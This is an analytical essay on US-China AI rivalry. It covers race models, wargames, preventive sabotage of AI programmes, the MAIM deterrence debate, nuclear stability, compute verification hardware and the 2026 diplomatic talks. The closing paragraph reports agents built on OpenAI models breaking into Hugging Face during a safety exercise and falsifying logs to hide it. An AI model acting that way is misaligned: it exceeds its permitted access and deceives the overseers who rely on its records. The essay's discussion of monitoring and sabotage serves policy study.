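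Role-playing games include some of what the equations omit. Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin and colleagues began developing in 2018, puts players in charge of the American and Chinese governments and of leading AI companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presented an early version as a way to explore plausible futures and find the important decisions in them.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Stealing AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common moves. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Players who agreed to slow down found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, but when one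 bloc was losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

These games suggest that spying, lying and war are central to such a race, but they are weak evidence of how often any of this would happen in reality. The lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, and the game was designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators also did not compare groups given different amounts of information, so the games cannot show how much information is safest.

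*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which paired participants could see each other's progress. In each round, they chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Participants chose them more often when behind and less often when ahead. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one.

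Those findings fit the mathematical model, in which the side that is behind acts recklessly, better than the historical examples, in which it stayed calm. But the effect of race position was statistically fragile, and the researchers tested for it only after their planned tests had found nothing. All the participants could also see the positions in the race, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if those positions had been hidden.

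### Which race are the United States and China running?

Much about the leading commercial models is public, and the best Chinese ones seem to be only months behind. This roughly matches the case in the Emery-Xu model where information is public and the gap between the two countries is small. If the race is decisive, that combination is the most dangerous one in the model.

Military AI is closer to the model's private-information case, and in some ways to its no-information case, because neither country has tested its systems in a war against the other. In the model, states that do not know their own strength take the fewest risks, but real governments rarely behave as if they knew nothing. They judge their strength from classified tests and past victories, and may trust that judgment more than they should.

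Unreleased models create the kind of delay Fudenberg and Koh describe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and other American AI leaders soon supported the idea. That month, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that Gan describes as auditing safety without limiting speed. A Chinese official cannot easily tell from outside whether these companies have slowed their internal work. If Beijing has better spies in American laboratories than Washington has in Chinese ones, the Emery-Xu model does not cover their situation, because one side knows both capabilities and the other knows only its own.

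Decisiveness is the hardest thing to judge. It is probably low for target recognition or planning software, because a slightly better model matters less than good data and trained crews. It could be much higher for AI that speeds up AI research, since a small lead might then grow. For Rendall and colleagues, a key issue is whether the winner of a race to superintelligence could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. They warn that fear of this could push otherwise responsible officials to cut corners. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype that makes a race seem more decisive than it is, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but progress since then has made that forecast much less reassuring.

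The two governments may also disagree about how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state which thinks small leads matter little may still neglect safety if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. If that belief is wrong, publishing test scores would not correct it, because the scores don't show how much the rival thinks a lead matters.

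## Attacking a rival's programme on uncertain evidence

A government that expects to lose a race for powerful AI can try to stop the leader by force. It might corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre or hit the building with missiles. Its motive is that nobody can hold the leader to a promise of restraint once the leader is far stronger, which is known as the commitment problem. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the race for human-level AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider attacks meant to secure an advantage, which might tempt the state that is ahead.

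Mueller thinks the decision to attack depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on the real state of the technology. A government could therefore start a war to prevent something that was never going to happen.

### One warning can be enough

Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm from losing the race, and 20 from the retaliation, lost trade and diplomatic damage that would follow a successful attack on the rival's programme. Attacking is then the better choice if the state thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is close to winning.

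The state starts with an estimate of 10%, so it waits. Then it notices a warning sign, such as the rival's best researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had gone silent on nuclear fission and concluded, correctly, that the United States was working on a bomb. But researchers also stop publishing for duller reasons, such as commercial secrecy. Say the sign appears in 80% of cases in which a rival is close and in 10% of cases in which it is not. In 100 such situations, the state would see this:

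| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is close | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Rival is not close | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Only 8 of the 17 warnings are true, so one warning raises the state's estimate from 10% to 47%. The state attacks even though the warning is more likely false than true. Its reasoning is sound, because it would now lose 47 on average by waiting and 20 by attacking.

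If better intelligence cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2%, mistaken attacks would drop from nine to about two. The eight rivals that really were close would still come under attack, so openness protects a state only if it has no dangerous lead to reveal.

The state could also wait for a second, independent report with the same error rates and attack only if that report also contained a warning. Its average loss would fall from 20 to 18. But this assumes the rival makes no progress in the meantime. If a rival that is close has more than about a 7% chance of finishing before the second report arrives, the state does better to attack at once. Fast progress in AI can therefore make governments quicker to attack even if their evidence is no worse than before.

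### Suspicion without news

A government watching a rival's weapons programme may become more alarmed even when it sees no warning signs. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model one state trying to build a nuclear bomb and another watching it. The programme has an early stage and a final stage, and the watcher only occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. The watcher tolerates the programme at first and attacks when a bomb seems imminent.

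Bas and Coe prove that the watcher's estimate rises with every period in which it hears nothing, because the programme has had more time to advance. Suppose that an early-stage programme has a 10% chance each year of reaching the final stage, and that a final-stage programme has a 20% chance each year of producing a bomb. Their formula then gives these estimates:

| Years without news | Estimated chance that the programme is in its final stage |
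|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 23% |
| Very many | 44% |

In this example, a state that attacks when it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival's programme has passed the early stage would do so after four years without news. A reliable report that the programme was still in that stage would return the estimate to zero, so the rival could avoid an attack by proving this every three years.

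The estimate levels off at 44% because the model assumes that everyone would know at once if the programme produced a bomb, and a programme that had spent many years in its final stage would probably have produced one. A first nuclear test is hard to miss, but a laboratory could finish a powerful AI system in secret. Without the assumption of immediate detection, the chance that the programme was in its final stage or already complete would be 34% after four years and would keep rising towards certainty.

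Bas and Coe show that chance, in when a nuclear programme advances and when the other side finds out, can lead to a state unexpectedly getting the bomb, crises over suspected progress and mistaken preventive wars. They also report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of what happened between real nuclear aspirants and their potential attackers. Less intuitively, they conclude that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, perhaps because a rival that trusts its intelligence will leave an early programme alone for longer.

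Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 suggests that a government may need little certainty before attacking a rival's programme. Iran had enriched uranium to 60% purity, short of the 90% normally used in weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, Western intelligence agencies and international inspectors worried about faster enrichment and reduced access, but still believed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. The case shows that a state may not wait for others to agree that the danger is imminent, but it does not prove that uncertainty caused the attack, because Israel also had its own intelligence and other grievances against Iran.

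### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed using the threat of preventive attack to restrain states from seeking dominance through AI. They reasoned that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. Rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project before it succeeded, so no state should expect a bid for dominance to work.

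They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. The main difference is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack everyone can see, whereas AI sabotage has to come before the rival finishes. The saboteur therefore needs to know how far the rival has got.

Sabotage would become more severe if the rival carried on. A state might first corrupt a training run in secret, then mount open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to agree on ways to check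 what the data centres do.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, doubts that the two sides could observe each other well enough. Arnold raises four problems:

- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of them.
- A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a foreign intelligence agency had understood it.
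- At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, several more work in allied countries, and some of them spread their work over many sites.
- A spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too, so the spying that MAIM depends on may itself look like an attempt to win the race.

Arnold also expects states to protect themselves from sabotage by spreading false information that makes their progress look slower. Rivals would then have little reason to believe a state that honestly said it was far from superintelligence. If each government expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

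### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Even perfect observation might not make MAIM work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state which gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three added that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

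The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, was also sceptical. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) assesses the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to observe that line and explain it clearly, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival must take such harms and gains into account.

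MIRI finds the red line particularly weak. AI already does part of AI research, and its share can grow so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, so a foreign government has even less chance. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but MIRI objects that a government may need that access before it can make a precise threat.

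MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued. MIRI would therefore move the red line to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. But this would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

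In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states will spy, misjudge one another and consider sabotage with or without written rules, and that agreed steps of escalation would at least make their behaviour more predictable. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, because sabotage slows the project even if nobody claims it.

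Hendrycks and Khoja's reply on red lines is less convincing. They argue that vague threats can work, since American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a government that suspects a secret recursion may be wrong about whether it is happening at all. A rival that has done nothing forbidden could then come under attack without understanding why.

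In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such pressure will delay AI by at least six months. This figure is the product of three personal estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Each estimate could easily be far off, but on these numbers China is more likely to attempt sabotage (42%) than to make the United States slow down (25%).

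### Fear for the nuclear deterrent

A government might also worry that a rival's secret AI can find its nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers deter attack partly through a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with weapons that survive a first strike. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles help provide this ability because they are hard to find.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely decide whether it uses AI in dangerous ways. A confident state can keep people in charge of early warning and wait for better information, but a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may accept less reliable machines because they are faster. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may therefore be more tempted by automation than the United States.

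Confidence matters more than the rival's true ability because a government can act only on what it believes. The table separates the two.

| | The state trusts its forces to survive | The state fears that its rival can find them |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot find them | Neither side has a reason to hurry | The state takes risks to protect itself from a capability that does not exist |
| The rival can find them | The state stays calm, but the rival may be tempted to strike | Both sides have a reason to act first |

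The upper right case is especially hard to resolve. Suppose China suspected that the United States had a secret programme for finding Chinese mobile missiles. An American denial would also carry little weight, because the United States could issue one whether or not the programme existed, and it could not easily prove that it had no such software.

China would then have several ways to protect its retaliatory force, most of them dangerous. It could launch on warning, firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed. It could authorise local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the leadership. In a severe crisis, it could strike first for fear of losing its weapons. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is working towards a launch-on-warning capability, though American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons give Beijing reasons to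 do so that are unrelated to AI.

The risk of launching on warning became clear in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction and told his superiors so. Horowitz worries that a future officer may trust an AI system more than Petrov trusted his computer, particularly since engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks for lack of real ones.

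States could also add weapons that are harder to find or intercept. In the RAND collection, Fearon suggests that a government worried about a first strike could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in space or even inside the rival's territory. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of concern about American missile defences. Such weapons might restore a state's confidence that it can retaliate, but with weaker human control over them and more chances for accidents or theft.

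### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

AI could help with both kinds of search. Drones could watch roads for long periods while software combined their pictures with satellite images and intercepted signals. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines use, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz reports that the US Navy's Task Force Ocean has collected ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people do.

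After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker still has to hit it before it moves too far. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres from where the satellite saw it. With a ten-minute flight, it can be about seven kilometres away, still too far for most conventional warheads to destroy it. The attacker would need to track every launcher continuously and redirect its missiles in flight, while the defender used decoys and tried to jam the tracking drones.

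The physical obstacles at sea are more severe. Underwater drones are small, so they carry limited power and equipment. Radio travels poorly through seawater, so the drones cannot easily send what they find to a distant headquarters. Horowitz concludes that tracking submarines reliably would require a very large number of sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics. A better AI model could pick out a faint submarine noise from a recording, but a navy would still need a working microphone in the right part of the ocean.

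The public evidence therefore suggests that no state can count on destroying a large, well-hidden nuclear force with the help of AI. It gives less reason to believe that no state can track part of such a force, because the most useful results would be secret. During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines far better than most outside experts realised. Horowitz says the danger would grow if AI and its supporting technologies improved faster than most experts expect. Small forces are more exposed than large ones, since a country with only a few submarines may have just one at sea.

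False confidence could be dangerous well before the technology works. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people expect too much of a new technology at first, then too little after some disappointments, and gradually learn what it can do. While expectations are too high, one government may think its tracking software is good enough for an attack, and its rival may fear that it is. Each would then have good reason to fear the other, even though both overestimate the software.

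### Why governments may hold back

The warning example makes a preventive attack look easy to justify because it assumes that the attack always works and costs only 20. If the attack might fail, the state needs to be more certain that the rival is close before attacking. The minimum probability it needs is the cost of the attack divided by the loss the attack would prevent on average if the rival is close.

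| Cost of the attack | If it always works | If it works half the time | If it works a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 60 | 60% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

After one warning, the state's estimate was 47%. At that estimate, it would no longer attack if the cost were 60, or if an attack costing 20 had only a one-in-four chance of working. Missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres probably belong in the bottom row, because they could lead to nuclear war and might only delay the rival's programme.

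The history of nuclear programmes gives some support to this view. The United States considered attacking China's programme before its first test. In 1963 the Kennedy administration raised the idea of joint action with Moscow, which was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the following month. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, a small number given how many states have explored the technology. Almost all the targets were in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China, which both have them, have more reason for caution than most past attackers did.

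The harm from losing an AI race may also be less than 100. Fearon argues that a state with a secure nuclear force can still deter an invasion by a much richer and more advanced rival, as North Korea does today. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies reach human-level AI first, then steal or copy their work and put it to better use. If losing did 40 units of harm instead of 100, an attack that did 20 would require an estimate of 50%, and one warning would not be enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead, so that falling behind would not be a disaster.

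Governments can also make their programmes harder to attack by hiding, strengthening or spreading out their facilities, as Mueller notes, but this can increase suspicion. A rival that could no longer see the main data centres would have less chance of destroying them, but its estimate of the programme's progress would rise with each year without new information, as in Bas and Coe's model. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as evidence that a state intended to seek dominance, although a state that only feared sabotage would fortify its facilities in the same way.

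None of this rules out smaller attacks. A covert cyberattack might cost only 5 and work a quarter of the time. According to the table, it would be worthwhile at an estimate of 20%, the same as for an attack that costs four times as much and always works. Retaliation is also less of a deterrent if the attacker expects to stay hidden. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might even accept retaliation against its own AI industry, since it has less to lose there than the leader.

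Covert sabotage is therefore the most plausible form of preventive attack between great powers, and its secrecy creates a further chance of error. Large training runs sometimes fail because of faulty chips or bad code. A government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for such a failure and retaliate for an attack that never took place.

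## What rivals can share without giving a capability away

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leaders dismissed the offer, known as Open Skies, as a plan for spying. If they had accepted, American fears of a bomber gap would probably have ended fairly quickly. American planners would also have learned where the Soviet bombers were parked and how few there were.

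### How much inspection is enough

Inspection that reassures a rival can also help it plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. If one side needs to see more to be reassured than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement, even when both would save money by arming less.

After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had wide access to Iraqi sites in the 1990s. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and some of the targets belonged to the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to those forces' communications. Saddam therefore had a realistic reason to obstruct inspectors even if he had no banned weapons left. Many American officials took the obstruction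 as evidence that he had them, but they found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

Inspectors need fewer visits if they can tell from outside which buildings could house a forbidden project. Suppose a state has 100 data centres, and a forbidden military project would occupy five of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 42% chance of finding it. To reach 95% they must visit 45, and each visit may reveal details of power supplies, staff and security that would help their own government plan a strike. If the project could run only in ten buildings that look different from the rest, visiting four of those ten would give inspectors a 98% chance of finding it.

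Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) develop this point in *Dual Use Deception*. They classify a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and by how closely it is tied to the rest of the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to visit more places. When the technology is closely tied to everything else, each visit reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Military AI has both problems, so it falls in the category where they consider arms control least likely.

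### Why the weaker side resists

A state has more to lose from openness if its rival overestimates its strength. Suppose B's true chance of winning a war is 30%, but A thinks it is 50%. With the usual prize of 100 and a loss of 10 to each side from fighting, A will let B have up to 60. If inspectors revealed the truth, A would concede at most 40. B would still prefer that to war, which is worth only 20 to it, so openness would give B a worse deal but would not cause a war.

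A small nuclear force also depends on secrecy to survive. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued that China's deterrent has worked because an attacker could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. Disclosing the number and locations of those weapons would reduce that doubt.

Beijing has consistently rejected talks with Washington and Moscow on cutting nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In July 2024 it also suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States to protest arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese scholars have objected to cooperation on AI safety on different grounds, arguing that China should not have to submit to testing rules that Washington writes alone.

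These statements fit the theory, but weakness is not the only possible reason for them. A government that was secretly ahead might also refuse inspections, and it would be unlikely to say why. China is more open than the United States in one respect, since its companies release more of their best models for anyone to download. Those companies gain users by being open, but the PLA would get no comparable benefit from publishing a list of its missile sites.

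The stronger side can be more relaxed about talking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### What each measure can clear up

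Confidence-building measures are more modest than a treaty. They are voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their forces, and they differ in which uncertainties they reduce.

| Measure | What it mainly clarifies | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | The cause of an incident, and intentions during a crisis | What either side's forces can do |
| Advance notice of tests and exercises | Intention, and sometimes a system's existence | How well the system works |
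| Published doctrine | Intention, though weakly | Whether commanders would follow it |
| Exchange of testing methods | How to interpret claims about performance | The results of secret tests |
| Observed exercises | Existence, and part of performance | Whatever the host leaves out |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | The existence and scale of large projects | The quality of the methods, and what the models are for |

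Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. The message was easier to believe because Soviet ships were nearby and could see where the aircraft went.

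In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions and mock attacks at sea, and dangerous encounters became less frequent. The rules worked because neither navy wanted accidents, but the rules could not stop either side from taking risks deliberately. In February 1988, Soviet vessels bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed.

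The Stockholm agreement of 1986 made the rules on notice of military exercises in Europe much stricter. It required 35 states to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. The states could also demand inspections at short notice, and American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. These rules would have made it harder to disguise a surprise attack as training.

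Those thresholds would not have covered a headquarters exercise such as Able Archer 83, nor would they cover rehearsals with AI planning software. A navy could reasonably announce a trial of 500 drone boats, just as China notified Washington of a long-range missile test in September 2024. But governments are unlikely to announce every weekly change to their targeting software.

Published doctrine is easier to produce but also easier to doubt. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Chinese reader learns from it how American officials want to use such weapons and what their lawyers will ask about. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American planners still do not rely on that promise.

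### Counting computation without reading it

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way for inspectors to check that a warhead is genuine without seeing its design. The warhead's owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the opposite of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. Inspectors then send neutrons through the warhead being checked. If it is genuine, the two patterns cancel out and all the detectors show the same reading, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose at random which detectors go with which warhead, so the owner can't cheat by loading some of them to match a fake.

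Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees aim at something similar for AI chips. The idea is to build a second, small processor into each chip's package to check how its owner uses it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how rival states might use such devices. An agreement to give notice of very large training runs could work like this:

1. Both governments examine the published design of the device and its software, so neither has to trust the other's engineers.
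2. They agree on a rule, such as notice of any run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations.
3. The device counts the chip's calculations and exchanges totals with the other chips working on the same run, because an owner could otherwise split one run into many small ones.
4. It signs a short statement, with a secret digital key, that the run stayed below the limit or went above it. The data and the model never leave the building.
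5. If someone opens the package, sensors in a sealed enclosure erase the key and the chip can no longer sign anything.
6. Changing the rule requires digital signatures from both governments.

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and spends 40% of its time on useful work. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days would do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the limit for giving notice. About 29,000 chips would reach the limit in the same time. The other government would learn whether a run had reached the limit, but not whether the model plans air raids or translates novels.

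That ignorance protects the owner, but it also makes the scheme less useful for estimating military strength. A targeting model may need far less computation than the limit. The limit also becomes looser as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months, as it did for image recognition in the 2010s, a laboratory could match today's notifiable run after 27 months with an eighth of the computation, without notifying anyone.

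The scheme also covers only chips that contain the device. China makes its own chips, and both countries already have large numbers of chips without the device. Trust in the hardware would also be hard to win. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. The device would therefore have to be built with engineers from both countries or in a factory that both could inspect, and neither arrangement exists.

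### Proving restraint

Hardware of this kind could also help a state show that it is not racing for a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats such reassurance as a costly signal, meaning one that a state racing in secret would find harder to send.

Suppose B will sabotage A's AI programme if it sees more than a 20% chance that A is racing in secret, and it puts that chance at 30%. A would lose 15 units of value from sabotage. It could instead accept permanent monitoring of its data centres, which would expose secrets worth 5. If A is not racing, accepting leaves it 10 better off than being sabotaged. If A is racing, monitoring would also take away its chance of a surprise victory, worth another 40, so it would refuse. Since only a state that is not racing would accept, B can leave alone any state that does.

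The monitoring can work even if some racing states accept it and hide their real work elsewhere. If B initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is racing, B will still hold back as long as monitoring deters at least 42% of racing states from accepting it. If B starts at 60%, monitoring has to deter about 83% of them. A state can therefore show restraint most easily before its rival has become very suspicious.

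Coe and Vaynman's obstacle reappears if the monitoring exposes more. If A lost 20 from the exposure instead of 5, even a restrained A would rather suffer sabotage than accept the monitoring. B would therefore learn nothing from the refusal, keep its estimate at 30%, and attack a state that was doing nothing wrong. Reducing the exposure enough to lower that loss to 5 could prevent the attack, even if the monitoring became somewhat easier to cheat.

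A signal of restraint also loses value over time, because a state that is holding back this year may change its mind next year. Its rival therefore needs continuing access, which is harder to grant than a single visit and easier to withdraw in a crisis.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing that involves inspection. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They offered no way to check compliance, and neither country had to disclose anything about its command systems.

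Officials had held a round of AI talks in Geneva that May. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House and the State Department led the Geneva talks for Washington and treated them as specialised work on risk. Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen climate talks.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke afterwards of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to Brookings (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a matching statement.

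The first round took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Economic officials therefore run the AI talks, while defence officials discuss crises separately.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that, according to China's foreign ministry, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

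The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, with Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, leading the American side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei leading the Chinese side. They discussed practical ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon described no specific agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. From 18 to 20 November, officers in Shanghai reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The memorandum was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

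### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

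Bessent said of the agreement that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. In the Iran campaign, confirming each strike would have meant about 13,000 human decisions in 38 days, or some 340 a day, while approving the whole operation could have meant one.

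The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
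|---|---|---|
| May: purpose of the talks | Best practices to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| September: name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term the leaders had agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| September: incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
| November: human control | Humans involved in major military operations | AI always under human control |
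| November: form of the promise | Bessent's television interview | Official account of Xi's remarks, with no military limits |

The accounts agree most closely on the incident channel and least on military AI. Beijing may have accepted the military limit in private and seen no reason to publish it, so its absence from the official Chinese account does not show that China rejected it. But a Chinese commander who read only that account would find nothing in it that forbade an autonomous strike.

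TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, because a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program approved the launch. The promise may have been easy to make because it is hard to check and because it states an intention without revealing how well either country's systems perform.

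On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In it, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI.

United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the officials met or agreed on anything. Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

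### Who answers the AI hotline

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel could help prevent one if AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done.

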